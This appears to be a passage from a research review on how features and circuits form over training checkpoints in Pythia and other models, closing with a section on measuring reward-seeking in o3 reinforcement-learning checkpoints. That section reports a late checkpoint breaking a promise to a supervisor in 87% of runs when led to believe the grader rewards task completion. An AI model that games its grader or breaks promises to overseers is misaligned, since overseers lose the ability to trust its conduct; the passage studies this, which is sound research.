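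Stability also can't be the only test of a good description, because the vaguest descriptions are the most stable. "The model finds the name that appears only once" would stay true through almost any change inside the network, but it just restates the task. Duplicate-token heads help to detect the repeated name in the larger Pythia models, but not in the 160-million-parameter model. A description that covers both cases has to leave open how the model detects the repetition. Researchers can decide how much to leave open by asking which interventions' effects they want to predict.

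The algorithm can also change while the heads stay in place, as when induction heads turn into function-vector heads. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, may show different trends.

### Following features through pretraining

Attention heads are easy to track across checkpoints because a model has a fixed number of them. Features are harder to track because researchers have to find them first, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that matching the features of separately trained autoencoders is error-prone. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by initializing each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, so a feature usually kept the same index.

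Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which is a single autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. It approximates the activations at checkpoint t as

b_t + the sum over features i of f_i × d_i,t,

where b_t is a constant. The number f_i is how strongly feature i responds to a token, and it is the same for all checkpoints. The direction d_i,t can differ from one checkpoint to the next, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present. Suppose a feature responds to some token with strength 2. If its direction has length 0 at step 512 and 0.8 at step 10,000, it contributes nothing at the first checkpoint and 1.6 at the second.

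Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed before training and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at about step 1,000, when the directions of most features also turned sharply. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help to predict what followed it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

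In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate autoencoders on six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. In the first few checkpoints, features mostly responded to random fragments. Many features then responded to only one of the languages. Later, more features responded to text with the same meaning in both languages, such as passages that define a term.

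| | Model | What forms early | What forms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Features for single tokens, often present before training | Features for concepts, mostly gradually |
| Inaba and colleagues | Japanese–English, 1.8 billion | Features for tokens in one language | Features for meanings shared by both languages |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 6.9 billion | Features for the previous token | Induction features and features for the wider context |

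In all three studies, features tied to particular tokens come before more abstract ones, though the trend is loose in places. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the correlation between these ratings and the time each feature peaked was only 0.31. Xu and colleagues measured how similar a feature's 25 strongest examples were to one another at each checkpoint, but they chose those examples at the final checkpoint. The similarity therefore had to end high, and only how it changed before then is informative.

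### Whether features decided anything

Inaba and colleagues used checkpoints to choose between two explanations of how their model learned. It could have learned each language separately and then connected them, or learned shared concepts from the start, and the checkpoints support the first explanation. But either history could end in the same final features, so the result doesn't help to choose between accounts of what the final model computes.

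Ge and colleagues' dates for induction bear more directly on a dispute about mechanism. Olsson and colleagues described two circuits for copying, and only the first relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Ge and colleagues found that previous-token features formed before induction features, as that circuit requires. But previous-token features are simple, and simple features tend to form early whatever the model uses them for. We would probably see the same order if the model used the second circuit, so the likelihood ratio between the two circuits is close to 1.

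The dates also depend on what researchers measure. Tigges and colleagues found that most Pythia models' induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. Most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found emerged ten to a hundred times later. This may be because many of these features respond to repetition only in particular kinds of text, which the model learns to treat separately long after the heads can copy. Using the features to date the heads would put them far too late.

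Ge and colleagues' most detailed case was verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor to the right answer at different points in training, so, as with the name-mover heads, the model did the same task with different parts over time. Ablating a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the tasks throughout training, which is the evidence that the model used them.

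Even a single feature's history can be described in more than one way. In Xu and colleagues' series of autoencoders, some features shifted from one meaning to another. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder would instead show such a shift as one feature fading while another grew, because each of its features has to respond to the same text at every checkpoint. Both descriptions could fit the same network. Researchers who hope to use training history to choose between explanations therefore have to check that the history doesn't depend on their method.

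### Reward-seeking in a frontier model

The models in these studies are small by the standards of the leading AI companies, and the public record covers mostly pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that a grader scores highly. A model can learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

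*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two in OpenAI's checkpoints. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. To test honesty, they fine-tuned two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In each pair, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave every copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed.

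| | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also applied the procedure to all four checkpoints with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preference had more influence at the late checkpoints than at the early ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in the grader's influence was clear in some tests and uncertain in others, and it comes from a single run.

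This behavioural test shows that what the late checkpoint does depends heavily on what it believes the grader rewards. It does not identify which components represent the grader or how they affect the output. Intervening on the beliefs of a single checkpoint is enough to distinguish between the two explanations. The series of checkpoints also shows that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, which matters to anyone who wants to prevent it.

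Højmark and colleagues also describe internal evidence from Anthropic. In its model Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish environments that are easy to cheat in from others, and this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This evidence is closer to a mechanism, though it doesn't identify a circuit. OpenAI's post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, classes it as evidence that the model is aware of graders, not as a direct measurement of reward-seeking. The post recommends checking for reward-seeking during training, which for now only the companies and those they invite can do, since the checkpoints are not public.

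### Measuring what checkpoints save

He and colleagues' procedure for certifying that a small set of heads carries a model's answer could measure how much checkpoints help, because it counts the interventions that each claim needs. Researchers could run it on the final Pythia models, using the sentences about John and Mary, and compare two ways of weighting the candidate sets. One would use a search of the final model, as He and colleagues did, and the other would use the heads' scores at earlier checkpoints. If the checkpoint scores led to clearly fewer interventions, and did so across the extra seeds in PolyPythias, training history would have helped to identify a mechanism outside toy networks.

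Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that weights based on the period when the model first learned the task could mislead, because they would favour the layer-4 head that later stopped copying names. Researchers should therefore compare weights from early, middle and late checkpoints, which would also show how quickly such evidence goes out of date.

Only OpenAI or its partners can take the next step on reward-seeking. They could look for directions in the activations of the early and late o3 checkpoints that represent what the grader rewards, remove them, and repeat the promise test. As a control, they would remove random directions of the same size. If the late checkpoint's 78-point gap shrank only when they removed the grader directions, the model's behaviour would depend on that representation. If the early checkpoint already had the same directions, but removing them made no difference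 there, reinforcement learning would have taught the model to use a representation it already had.
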